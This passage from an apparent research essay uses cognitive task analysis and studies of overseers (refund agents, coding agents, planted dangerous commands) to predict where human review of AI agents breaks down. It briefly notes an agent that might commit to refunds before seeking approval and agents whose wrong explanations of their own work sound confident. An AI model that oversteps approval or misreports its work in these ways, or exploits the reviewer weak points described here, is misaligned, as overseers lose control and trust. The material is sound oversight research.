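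A decision ladder is most needed for deciding whether to pay a large refund. For example, a customer writes that a $240 lamp arrived broken, and the agent recommends paying the refund.

| What the overseer does | What she should then know | What she lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the case | A large claim is waiting | Nothing |
| Reads the evidence (1 minute) | What the customer wrote, and what the photo shows | Information: the screen has only the agent's summary, and the originals are in another program |
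| Works out what happened (½ minute) | Whether the lamp broke on the way, broke later or never broke | Information: the carrier's damage report comes the next day |
| Looks for a pattern (2 minutes) | Whether the same customer or photo has turned up before | Time for the search; information about refunds under $200, which she never sees |
| Checks the policy (½ minute) | Whether this kind of damage qualifies | Nothing |
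| Pays, refuses or asks for more proof (½ minute) | What happens next | Time: if she asks, the case returns tomorrow and she has to read it again |

A full review takes four and a half minutes, and she has three. She will have to skip a step, probably the search for a pattern, because skipping it saves the most time and nothing on the screen reminds her to do it. The analyst can therefore predict that overseers will catch claims that break the policy but miss false claims that satisfy it, especially when the same person makes several. The ladder also suggests that oversight will work for the policy check, which takes half a minute and uses a document she already has.

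The situation awareness requirements show a related gap. Five claims for the same lamp in one morning could mean a faulty batch, with fifty more claims to come, or several people submitting the same photo. To tell which, she would first have to know there were five. If four of the customers paid less than $200 for the lamp in a sale, their claims never reach her, and she sees only one.

She could also skip from the first row to the last by reading "recommend paying" and clicking. An analyst can draw that shortcut on the ladder, but the ladder doesn't show how often people will take it.

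The example partly answers the objection that nobody can list an agent's possible actions. The agent might reach its recommendation in thousands of ways, but the ladder describes the overseer's decision, which is the same each time. This works as long as the agent's only important action is paying. If it can also write to customers, it might promise the refund before it refers the case, and the overseer would then be deciding whether to break a promise. Mitchell and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent may do without approval, to save people's attention for real decisions. Such limits would also make the analysis more complete, because an analyst can list the permitted actions without listing every sequence in which the agent might take them.

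### Asking today's experts about tomorrow's job

An analyst who invents the scenario alone will include only the problems they think of. Two military projects sought help from people with related experience.

Shadrick and colleagues, at the US Army Research Institute, thought existing forms of CTA were good at collecting what experts know but not at getting them to produce new knowledge about a future force. Their method, FLEX, has six phases. The researchers choose a problem, study how people deal with it now, and write a scenario with branches for the points on which experts disagree about the future. In the fourth phase, experts watch a short multimedia presentation of the scenario and solve the problem aloud, using only the equipment they are supposed to have by then. Later participants see the earlier answers and can criticise or improve them, and the experts who gave them can then respond.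 In the fifth phase, a different small group tries to agree on a solution. The researchers may repeat the fourth and fifth phases several times before writing up the results in the sixth.

Experts on a technology tend to overrate its prospects, and making people solve a concrete problem is meant to curb this optimism. It didn't work for every officer. Some could not think beyond current doctrine, and some who had studied the Army's plans for the future had trouble criticising them, but others gave original and well-reasoned answers. The researchers had the impression that skill at present-day operations did not predict who would do well. So a company planning its refund agent should probably not rely only on its best customer service clerk, and might also ask a fraud investigator and someone from the warehouse.

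Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, interviewed 27 unmanned-vehicle experts about a job some twenty years away, in which one person would manage several vehicles on several missions. First, six experts helped to correct a chart of the core tasks, arranged by role and by whether the person was monitoring, detecting, assessing or deciding. Another 13 then rated, on a five-point scale, how automated each task was and how automated it should be in future. The last eight said what information they would need from a system that automatically detected problems.

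The experts marked most current tasks as fully human. For the future, they wanted much more automation in detecting and assessing problems, but more human involvement in decisions. The interviewers had told them that a human supervisor would always be critical, which weakens the finding about decisions.

The experts' knowledge of present difficulties is probably more reliable. Pilots of the Reaper drone, for example, get the same altitude alert whether or not the aircraft will correct itself, and have to check other screens to find out. Someone with ten drones would have this problem with each of them. Cook and Smallman accept that current users "cannot definitively envision the future supervisor's job", but argue that much of the core work will remain and that future supervisors will have the same limited attention and memory as today's.

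### Constraints instead of current practice

Cognitive work analysis turns that defence into a method. Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues developed it in Denmark. It maps the constraints on how a job could be done instead of how people currently do it. Elix and Naikar argue in *Designing safe and effective future systems* that this makes it suitable for analysing the demands of systems that do not yet exist. Miller and Feigh apply it to human spaceflight in *Addressing the envisioned world problem*. In Sushereba and colleagues' summary, Miller and Feigh hold that physical laws, human abilities and legal limits will mostly carry over, and that the analyst must work out with the people concerned which other constraints will change.

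In the refund example, the shop can learn that a lamp is broken only from the customer, the carrier or the warehouse. Once it has paid, it may struggle to get the money back. Both facts hold however careful the overseer is and whichever agent the shop buys. The habit of checking claims in the order they arrive is not a constraint, so an analyst should not count on it.

In practice the methods combine well. Sushereba and colleagues had to advise the US Army on the crew size for a future helicopter whose technologies had not been developed and whose missions the Army had not clearly defined. They mapped goals and functions, simulated workload, and held critical decision interviews with pilots, adding questions about possible new equipment and smaller crews. The helicopter would probably also do electronic warfare. As far as they knew, nobody in the Army did this from a helicopter, so they interviewed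 a Navy specialist.

### After launch

Together, these methods deal reasonably well with the lack of experts, but they are less good at predicting how people will adapt once the system is running. The operators whom Cook and Smallman met wrote on their screens with dry-erase markers to flag important readings and record starting values. One said it felt as though 90% of their training was about work-arounds. Before launch, an analyst might have predicted that the screens would make changes hard to notice, but is unlikely to have predicted that operators would write on them.

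Some adaptation is predictable, though, and the doubters have predicted some of it themselves. Dekker and Woods expected that controllers who stepped in late would have a fright and start stepping in early. Stepping in early prevents the problem but also removes any evidence that there was going to be one, so the controllers would gradually drift back to waiting. If this is right, an analyst could predict that they would not learn much from experience. An analyst could also safely guess that an organisation will use up spare time, but not when or how.

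Suppose that three months after launch the shop's overseer is rejecting only two refunds a day. Her manager raises the limit from $200 to $500 and gives her a second agent to supervise. Customers have learned that a photo is enough to get a refund. She hasn't opened an original message for weeks. The ladder still correctly shows what she would need to know to judge a $240 claim, but no person sees those claims now.

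Some parts of the forecast will therefore stay valid longer than others. The two-minute search and the next-day damage report will cause trouble until somebody changes the software or the contract with the carrier. A forecast of how carefully she reads may last only weeks. An analyst could note beside each prediction what would invalidate it, such as a new limit, a new version of the agent or a longer queue, and redo that part when it happens. Habits drift without any such event to mark the change. To detect drift, Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and planting known errors in live work. They warn that managers could misuse such records to judge employees' performance, and overseers who expect that may change how they work again.

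## Can overseeing AI agents become a skill?

Expert interviews are most useful where practice produces real skill. If people get better at supervising AI agents with practice, an analyst can ask experienced overseers what they look for and predict where less practised ones will miss it. If practice only makes them more confident, the interviews will mostly record that confidence. Years of experience don't prove skill, since simple formulas matched or beat clinical psychologists who had plenty of experience.

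The best-known attempt to say when experience produces skill is a 2009 paper by Kahneman and Klein. They expected to disagree on many issues. Klein had spent much of his career encouraging executives to rely on expert intuition, and Kahneman had spent much of his running experiments in which intuition went wrong. But they soon saw that their favourite examples did not conflict. They needed to explain why fire commanders can be skilled while assessors of officer candidates are not.

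### Two conditions for skilled intuition

They started from the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information provides the answer. A nurse who sees that a baby is ill is doing the same kind of thing as a child who sees that an animal is a dog. Two conditions follow from this definition.

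1. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things a person could observe and what happens next. The person need not be able to name the cues.
2. The person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them, through long practice with feedback that is rapid and unequivocal.

A burning building very probably gives early signs that it will collapse, but a share price probably gives no public sign of where it will go next, because the price would already reflect it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts made long-term political forecasts no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein thought the experts failed because the task was impossible. Valid cues don't have to give certainty, though. A poker player can improve over the years even though the right bet sometimes loses.

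Chess masters need an estimated 10,000 hours to learn their patterns, while a child learns to tell dogs from cats after far fewer examples. The experience also has to match the situation. Firefighters who have only fought house fires have had no chance to learn how a skyscraper behaves when its steel has lost its heat shielding.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein call a setting where this happens a *wicked environment*, a term they borrow from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. His example is an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and their illness seemed to prove him right.

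Even real experts are usually expert in only part of their job. In 1992 James Shanteau listed professions whose members perform well, such as livestock judges and test pilots, and others whose members perform poorly, such as stockbrokers and court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise*. They believe it is the rule, and that neither professionals nor observers can easily tell where the expertise stops.

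The conditions are easy to apply too generously. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which proposes using experts' knowledge to evaluate AI, suggests that important tasks in intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may meet them. But Shanteau's list of poor performers included both intelligence analysts and judges. Both sources could be right if they refer to different tasks, so whoever does the task analysis should probably test the conditions on one task at a time rather than on a whole profession.

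### What they still disagreed about

In *Conversations With Kahneman*, written after Kahneman's death in 2024, Klein called the paper's subtitle, *A Failure to Disagree*, "somewhat misleading because we disagreed all the time". Kahneman had said much the same in his lecture. Their disagreement was partly a matter of taste. Kahneman enjoyed seeing smug experts proved wrong, while Klein enjoyed stories of bureaucratic rules that led to stupid mistakes.

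Other differences between Kahneman and Klein would affect how a company organises oversight. In a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly soon after the paper appeared, Kahneman said he would trust intuition less than Klein would when a problem is unique or nearly so. They also disagreed about checklists. Klein wanted them for repetitive work in predictable settings, such as a pilot's checks before take-off. In less predictable settings, he argued, an "if this, then that" rule still requires an expert to judge whether "this" has happened. Kahneman thought people need checklists most in unpredictable settings, because checklists curb overconfidence.

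Kahneman and Klein also disagreed about when to start listening to intuition. Kahneman would wait until the information is in, because an early figure pulls later judgements towards it. Klein replied that people need a quick first impression to tell which information is relevant, and that without one they are overwhelmed. For someone reviewing a change to forty files, Kahneman's advice might be to read the code before the agent's summary, and Klein's to follow the first thing that looks odd. It isn't obvious who is right, and the answer could easily depend on whether the reviewer knows the program.

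They agreed that algorithms need human supervisors and that these supervisors grow less vigilant. But they did not apply their two conditions to the supervisors, who must also make judgements and may or may not have a chance to learn how.

### Do an agent's failures give a warning?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, sets requirements close to the first condition. Cues to a problem must be accessible, observable and timely, and the overseer must be able to notice them and tell them apart.

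Some of an agent's failures easily meet these requirements, such as failed tests and crashes. Failures that produce no obvious error are harder to classify. A program is a fairly regular environment, since the same code usually does the same thing with the same data, so anyone who looks in the right place can find evidence of a bug. However, the overseer often has to do something before that evidence appears.

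*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in two. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions. In one task, the code was supposed to calculate what a customer owed, but the faulty version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this defect. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

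Seventy-one attempts at tasks with silent defects produced usable results. Participants went beyond the supplied checks in 65 of them, but only 35 attempts included a targeted check that produced evidence capable of exposing the defect. Participants recognised what that evidence meant in 30 of those 35 attempts. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects, including two in other ways.

So recognition, the part of expertise that Kahneman and Klein explain, worked rather well. Most failures happened earlier, when people did not think of the test that would have given them something to recognise. Fire commanders have less of this problem because fighting a fire can also test their theory about it. When the officer at the plastics factory aimed water at the smoke and waited for it to turn white, he was putting out the fire and testing his theory at the same time. Someone who approves a change to a program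 does not test it by doing so, at least until the program is in use.

Some apparent cues are also useless. One of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that the agent's explanation of its actions was wrong 10% of the time. The wrong explanations sounded just as confident as the correct ones, so confidence didn't help to identify them.

### Do overseers find out what they missed?

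The officer learned within a minute whether his water was reaching the fire. A neonatal nurse who suspects an infection gets a blood test result, and if she misses one, the baby becomes visibly ill. An overseer who approves an error with no obvious symptoms may not find out for months, if ever. If she rejects a sound change, she probably won't find out either, because nobody will run it.

An overseer's environment can therefore be wicked in Hogarth's sense. Each approval that nobody complains about looks like evidence of good judgement. If the agent writes both the code and the tests from the same misreading of the task, the overseer gets quick, clear feedback that is wrong.

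Under these conditions we should expect people to gain experience without gaining much skill, and some evidence suggests that they do. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between participants' experience with agents and their success with silent defects. The study had 36 participants and relied on self-reported experience, so it could have missed a modest effect. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people blocked about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit probably explains most of that drop, but the repetition did not teach them to do better.

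Feedback seems to help. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants had fixed 28% of the silent defects in that first round, and they fixed 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they recognised the defect more often (54% of attempts, up from 31%), and their checks seemed better targeted. No comparison group did a second round without seeing results, so some of the gain may have come from practice. One participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap", so some may also have come from suspicion, and overseers at work have less reason to expect traps.

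The feedback did not teach people to recognise their own failures. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they had missed the defect. Average confidence across all the silent-defect tasks, caught or missed, barely changed between rounds, from 4.17 to 4.09. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Of the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, 10 rated themselves more thorough on the one they caught. An interviewer might therefore learn more by asking "Did you check this one as carefully as you usually do?" than by asking "How sure were you?"

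The extra alertness after a visible failure may also wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is a hint at most.

Field data give a more favourable picture of experienced overseers. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's usage study, reports that new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A naturalistic researcher would expect this of people who have learned when to step in. It would also happen if agents did more in each turn when nobody had to approve the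 steps, which would leave more to interrupt. The figures don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

### Skill at programming and skill at overseeing

Programming skill did predict success in the experiment. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, but the trend is plausible because someone who can't read the code has fewer ways to find what is wrong with it.

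*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 162 people who create software mainly by describing what they want to an AI. A third were professional developers, a third were novices and a third had no training. All three groups were about equally aware that AI-written code can be poor. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only people who said they never checked it were untrained. Those with less experience also found the code harder to understand when something went wrong. The survey relied on people's own reports and didn't test whether they catch errors, but it suggests that warning people about the risks will do little for those who lack the means to check.

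A senior programmer who has just started supervising agents looks like a case of fractionated expertise. Kahneman was most interested in professionals who apply knowledge that works well in one task to a different task, as this programmer does. The programmer's knowledge helps in judging what a piece of code does, but it may not help in judging whether an agent is likely to have misread the request or how far to trust its summary. Klein was interested in experts who meet an unfamiliar case while doing their usual task, and he counted the ability to notice that a case is unfamiliar as a mark of real expertise. A good programmer may well have that ability with code but lack it with agents.

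*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who know enough about the subject to judge an AI's output, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Domain experts clearly exist. An analyst predicting where oversight of a refund agent will fail can be fairly confident in what an experienced fraud investigator says about false claims, but should be more careful with what anyone says about the agent.

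The distinction also helps us judge whether skill survives when a new model arrives every few months. Following the same overseers through a change of model would test this directly, but without such a study we can still ask what each piece of knowledge is about. The engineer who doubted that the shop had 6,200 duplicate customers relied on knowledge of customers, which no new agent makes obsolete. One developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues had noticed that an agent began to do "random things" after 30 minutes to an hour, as it accumulated too much context. That cue was useful in the summer of 2025, but it is risky to apply it to agents that companies leave running for hours. It might now cause false alarms or, worse, make someone too trusting during the first half hour.

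Knowledge about AI agents can become outdated before anyone finishes studying them. When Anthropic published its comparison of automated checks in August 2026, it warned in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of its own check the week before, which could change the results. A fire commander with 23 years' experience has seen new equipment and building materials, but no comparable change in how fire behaves.

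| | Fire commander | Neonatal nurse | Overseer of coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there valid cues? | Yes, mostly in plain view | Yes, but subtle and spread over time | Yes for many errors, though the overseer often has to run a test to see them |
| Is there feedback? | Within seconds or minutes | Within hours or days, from tests and the baby's condition | Quick for visible errors; late or never for quiet ones and for wrong rejections |
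| Is there enough practice? | Often decades | Often years | Often years of programming, but much less of supervising agents |
| Do the lessons last? | Yes, except for unusual fires | Yes | Yes for the program and its users; perhaps only months for the agent's habits |

In the first row, the overseer is more like the commander and the nurse than like a stockbroker. The second row shows the most serious difference, and it is the one an employer can address, by telling overseers what they missed.

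### Shortcuts: skill or bias?

The interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues at Microsoft is the most detailed account of what experienced overseers do. They recruited developers through professional contacts and referrals from those contacts. Participants had to describe themselves as at least somewhat experienced with agents and use them for work at least once a week. Twelve of the 17 used them daily. The researchers had not planned to recruit mostly from Microsoft, but 12 of the 17 worked there because developers elsewhere hesitated to talk, citing confidentiality agreements. The interviews lasted about an hour.

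The researchers sorted the work into the four kinds already described: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result. They arrived at this order partly because they had asked about the time before, during and after a run. The developers seldom watched closely, perhaps partly because their agents usually finished within "a few dozen seconds to a minute".

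For the final review, they relied on four shortcuts:

- *Trusting the plan.* If the plan was good, they assumed that the agent had followed it. One developer said, "I don't care what it does in between."
- *Treating passed tests as proof.* Test results are much quicker to read than code.
- *Eyeballing.* They skimmed the summary, the list of functions or a diagram that the agent had drawn, and expected problems to stand out.
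- *Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.* When they didn't know a programming language or library, they deferred to the agent. One ran the same request through two agents and felt more confident if they agreed.

At first, one researcher saw these as risky shortcuts and the other saw them as ways of coping. After going back to the interviews to see why developers used them, the researchers concluded that the shortcuts were imperfect but necessary for a good enough review. The developers' reasons show that they weren't being lazy, but not that the shortcuts work, because a person can have good reasons for using a shortcut that misses half the errors.

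Kahneman and Klein explain why the two schools would judge the same developers differently. Naturalistic researchers compare professionals with the best people in their field, while heuristics-and-biases researchers compare them with the best possible use of the available information. The second standard is harder, and someone who is better than every novice can still fall well short of it.

A naturalistic researcher would therefore ask whether experienced developers use the shortcuts selectively, and there are signs that they do. One let the agent "run wild" on demonstration programs, while another read and approved every line of code that other systems depended on. Several pointed out that passing tests is only good evidence if the tests themselves are good. Klein has complained that the other school dwells on the drawbacks of mental shortcuts and neglects their benefits, and he calls the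 useful ones "positive heuristics".

A heuristics-and-biases researcher would want to count errors. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a study by Zhou and others that classed 48.8% of programmers' actions in AI-assisted work as biased. That figure doesn't measure how many errors the programmers missed, because a biased judgement can still be right. To find out whether trusting the plan is harmful, an experimenter would give developers sensible plans with code that departs from them, and count how many developers notice.

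A small calculation shows what such a test should look for. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, 100 of which contain a serious error, and the tests run on them never reject a sound change. Good tests catch 80 of the errors, so 920 changes pass and 20 of those are bad. Weak tests, perhaps written by the agent itself, catch only 20, so 980 changes pass and 80 of those are bad. A developer who treats a pass as proof that a change is sound is right 98% of the time with the good tests and 92% of the time with the weak ones. The two situations would feel much the same to the developer, but the weak tests let through four times as many errors.

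Any skill lies in knowing how good the tests are and reading the code when they are weak, so the shortcut itself is neither a skill nor a bias. Both schools could accept this criterion, and it is fairly easy to check. Researchers could give developers some changes with good tests and some with poor ones, and see whether they read the code more closely when the tests are poor. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas would probably do worst by this standard, because developers rely on this shortcut most when they are least able to tell whether it is safe. Agreement between two agents is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes.

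### Losing the skill, or never acquiring it

If overseers depend mainly on their knowledge of programming, it matters whether they keep it. The most often cited evidence comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of experienced doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After their hospitals introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of about a fifth. But the study was observational, so another change at the same time may have caused the drop. An earlier randomised trial had also found that this class of AI did not improve detection, which makes it less clear what the doctors had come to depend on.

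Aviation is the best-established case in the same review. Automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to stay aware of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Bainbridge had worried about both manual and cognitive skills. Losing the cognitive skills is worse for people overseeing agents, who have little use for fast typing but need to diagnose problems all the time. For software, the review found only industry usage data and self-reports, and no causal evidence yet that experienced developers lose skill.

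There is better evidence that beginners fail to acquire the skill. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports a randomised trial in which Anthropic had 52 mostly junior engineers work with an unfamiliar Python library. Those with AI help finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been chance, and scored 17 percentage points lower on a comprehension quiz straight afterwards. *Brainrot* (2026) adds that they were weaker at reading code and finding bugs, particularly if they had used the AI passively. Reviewers of an agent's work have to do both. The trial covered one short exercise, so it can't show what happens over a career.

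How people use AI help may affect their skill more than how often they use it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who asked a simulated AI for help did worse once it was gone. Their later skill depended more on how much they had kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they had asked for help. Those who reasoned for themselves may have been better at puzzles to begin with, though the statistical model was meant to estimate ability separately.

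If the result carries over to programming, a company could ask overseers to do an occasional task by hand, or to sketch their own solution before they open the agent's. The sketch would take time, but it would give them something to compare the agent's work with. Most people in the experiment with silent defects failed because they had nothing to compare it with.

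## How well the methods have been validated

"Validated" can mean several things when applied to task analysis. One row of the table from the invented interview about the customer database predicts that overseers will approve a bad plan when they have never worked with the records. A researcher could test the table's *reliability* by checking whether a second analyst would write the same row, its *completeness* by looking for difficult judgements it leaves out, or its *usefulness* for training by building a course for new reviewers around it and measuring how well the course works. None of these checks tests the *prediction*, which would require saving the table before the shop deploys its agent and seeing later whether people who don't know the records approve more bad plans.

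A method can do well on the other three and still predict badly. The rule airline pilots gave for engine fires would have passed as reliable and worth teaching, but it poorly predicted what they did in the simulator.

### Would another analyst find the same thing?

Interview results can vary because interviewers draw out different accounts or because analysts interpret the same account differently. Disagreement between analysts is easier to check, since they can work from the same transcript. *Protocols for CTA*, a manual of interview and analysis methods, describes the simplest way to do it. Two researchers separately code a transcript by sorting its statements into categories, then count how many statements they put in the same category. Researchers usually look for agreement of 85% or more. Once two people have reached that level, the manual allows one person to code the remaining transcripts.

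A figure of 85% sounds strict, but it can hide a lot of disagreement when the thing that matters is rare. Suppose a transcript contains 200 statements, and each of two analysts marks 20 of them as signs of a possible breakdown. If they disagree about 30 statements, they agree about the other 170, which is exactly 85%. Yet only 5 of the 20 statements on one analyst's list also appear on the other's. Most of their agreement concerns statements that neither of them marked. If they had each marked 20 at random, they would have agreed about 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

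kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Corrected for chance, the agreement is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a list of predicted breakdowns, the number of items two analysts had in common is therefore more informative than the percentage of the transcript they agreed about.

The manual lets analysts skip the check in some cases, such as when they have asked people directly what makes a task difficult. Robert Hoffman and his colleagues did this with weather forecasters. One task was to update the notices of significant weather every hour, and the interview notes include the remark that "Nothing in the work environment reminds the Observer to conduct the task." This is practically a prediction that someone will forget an update. Any two coders would agree that the remark describes a problem,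 but their agreement wouldn't show whether or how often observers forget.

Sometimes researchers can't compare experts because only one is available. This happened in a US Air Force project on planning airlifts, where only one person had mastered the planning software. The researchers left out points in the interview transcript that the interviewer had raised and the expert had only tacitly accepted. A company that has just introduced an AI agent could easily be in the same position, with one experienced overseer and an interviewer who already has firm ideas about what goes wrong.

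The 85% standard applies to reading transcripts, so it doesn't show whether a second interview would produce the same account. Testing this by repeating the interview is harder to do well, because the first interview affects the second. The engineer who worked out with an interviewer why the figure of 6,200 had bothered her would probably tell the story the same way a month later, but partly because she remembers telling it. Interviewing a different engineer avoids this problem, but if the second engineer doesn't mention the number of duplicates, the reason may be that the method is unreliable or that this engineer has never answered customers' emails.

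### What experts leave out

According to *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, medical experts who explain a procedure to novices typically leave out about 70% of the analytical and critical decisions it requires, because experience has made most of this knowledge unconscious. CTA helps somewhat. Surgical experts described an average of 22% more steps when they taught with CTA prompts than when they taught without them.

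These two figures count different things, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but they give a rough sense of scale. If reviewing an agent's plan takes 20 decisions and an expert mentions 6 of them, a 22% increase would bring the total to about 7. Prompting may well work better for decisions than for steps, since interviewers ask specifically about decisions, but even if it doubled the number mentioned to 12, the analyst would still miss 8.

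One remedy is to interview several experts. If each mentions 30% of the decisions, independently of the others, three experts would cover 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and five would cover about 83%. In practice they would cover less, because a decision that has become automatic for one experienced reviewer has probably become automatic for the others.

*Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, a 2021 meta-analysis, includes seven articles that explain how the researchers got their material, and in all seven they questioned more than one expert. Three used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts comment separately on a draft and revise it until they largely agree. The other four went back over documents or held discussions until they had an agreed text. Seeking consensus seems a good way to describe an operation that most surgeons perform in roughly the same way, but it may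 not suit predicting breakdowns. The most useful warning could come from the one person who happens to know how shop staff type in addresses, and seeking consensus might remove it.

Counting omissions also requires a fuller list to compare with. If other experts supply that list, a decision that none of them has noticed won't be counted as missing. In the case of the sales report that left out partly cancelled orders, a panel of developers could agree on a description of the review that looks complete, even though both the description and the list used to check it omit the decisive question about those orders.

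People also leave things out on purpose. Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, a post by a safety consultant, describes a research project on automation in intensive care, in which researchers learned that nurses sometimes gave an urgent drug without a prescription when no doctor was available. This broke the hospital's rules, but it was more acceptable if the nurse was experienced, the drug was fairly mild or the patient was already receiving it. The researchers suggested a system in which the nurse would record the drug at once and a doctor would authorise it afterwards. The nurses said this was impossible because management would only tighten the rules if it learned what they did.

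An overseer who approves commands without reading them has even more reason to keep quiet about it, since the shortcut protects only the overseer. If the analyst works for the overseer's employer, the overseer may describe the official procedure instead of the actual work, and the analyst will then predict failures in a procedure that nobody follows. Logs can partly solve this problem because they show how long each approval took, regardless of what the overseer says.

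### What training studies can show

The evidence that CTA is useful for training is much better. The paper on neonatal resuscitation cites a meta-analysis which found that courses based on CTA had a large advantage over courses whose designers had chosen the content in other ways. The average effect was 0.871 on a measure called Hedges's *g*:

*g* = (average score with CTA − average score without it) / standard deviation of the scores

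with a small correction for studies that have few participants. The standard deviation measures how widely scores differ from person to person. If it is 10 points on some test, then an effect of 0.871 means that the CTA group scored almost 9 points higher. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, the average trainee in the CTA group did better than about 81% of the comparison group.

An effect of 0.871 is large for a change in how designers choose the content of a course. However, the meta-analysis covered relatively few studies, and the effect varied substantially with the form of CTA and the kind of training, so it would be unwise to expect the same effect from any particular interview method applied to a new job.

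The surgical studies are weaker in that five of them measured trainees' knowledge before and after a CTA-based course without a comparison group. All five found a statistically significant improvement, but so would most studies of any competent course. The usual tests were multiple-choice questions or asking trainees to talk through the procedure, and someone who can explain an operation may still make mistakes while performing it. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, however, reports greater precision and fewer errors across surgery as a whole after CTA-based teaching than after traditional teaching. Militello also reports that the training her team developed from doctors' accounts of sepsis improved both recognition of the condition and patients' outcomes.

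A training course based on a cognitive task analysis can reduce errors even if the analysis missed many of the places where errors occur. Suppose an analyst predicts ten weak points in the review of an agent's work, and the company builds a course with a lesson on each. Reviewers were really failing at four points, and the analyst found two of them. The course will reduce errors at those two points, and its average results may look excellent. A study comparing reviewers with and without the course would not reveal the eight wrong predictions, because the unnecessary lessons did no harm beyond taking up time. It would also not reveal the two missed weak points, because both groups would keep failing there equally.

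In this example, the analyst predicted two of the four failures, and eight of the ten warnings were false alarms. That might satisfy a company that wants to train its reviewers, but it would badly mislead one deciding where it can safely do without a second reviewer, because failures occurred in two places the analyst considered safe.

The same caution applies to other kinds of success. Militello has combined CTA with other methods to help design teams of people and autonomous machines, and considers the combination successful in military and space operations. It gave designers valuable help they needed, but they can find an analysis helpful long before anyone learns whether its warnings were right.

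### Project Ernestine

Performance modellers have put a forecast through a much harder test, which a telephone company had planned for its own reasons. *Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1993) describes how NYNEX, the parent company of New England Telephone, was considering new workstations for the operators who answered when a customer dialled 0. They handled collect calls, calls billed to a card and other calls that needed a person's help. On each call, they had to settle who would pay, at what rate, and when the connection was complete enough for them to leave. NYNEX handled so many calls that saving an average of one second on each was worth about $3 million a year.

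The new workstation looked certain to be faster. It received data four times as fast as the old one, had a modern graphical display, and grouped the most common keys close together. It also required fewer keystrokes for most types of call. A simple calculation, based on savings of 0.28 seconds per keystroke removed and 0.88 seconds for the quicker display, predicted that calls would be 5.2% shorter on average. Gray and colleagues then weighted the types of call by how common they were and put the predicted saving at 18.6%, or 4.1 seconds a call, worth $12.2 million a year. The weighted figure is hard to reconcile with the steps they describe, which save at most about two seconds on any call. Both figures favoured the new workstation, and expectations like these persuaded NYNEX to pay for a trial.

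While the company prepared its trial, the researchers made their own forecast with CPM-GOMS, the version of GOMS that allows for overlapping actions. They went about it like this:

1. They wrote a script for a typical call of each type and filmed experienced operators handling the scripted calls on the old workstation.
2. They chose one recording of each type and drew a chart of every step in it. They took the durations of speech and key presses from the film. For steps that a camera can't see, they used averages from earlier research, such as 0.05 seconds for a simple mental step and 0.29 seconds for reading a short code.
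3. They then drew a second chart of the same call on the new workstation. The customer's words and the operator's typing speed stayed the same, but the keyboard layout, procedures and response times came from the manufacturer.

This produced 30 models, one for each of 15 types of call on each workstation. The researchers built them without seeing the trial data or watching any operator use the new workstation. Weighted by how common each type of call was, the models predicted that calls would take an average of 0.63 seconds longer on the new workstation.

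The charts showed why calls took longer on the new workstation. It filled the whole screen sooner, but took 0.57 seconds longer to show the first line. The operator needed only that line to choose a greeting, so every customer waited for it. The operator had been pressing most of the eliminated keys while talking or listening, so removing those keystrokes saved no time. In a call billed to a card, for example, the new procedure removed two keystrokes near the beginning, when the conversation determined how long the call took, and added one at the end, when everything else had finished, so the call took longer even though the operator pressed one key fewer.

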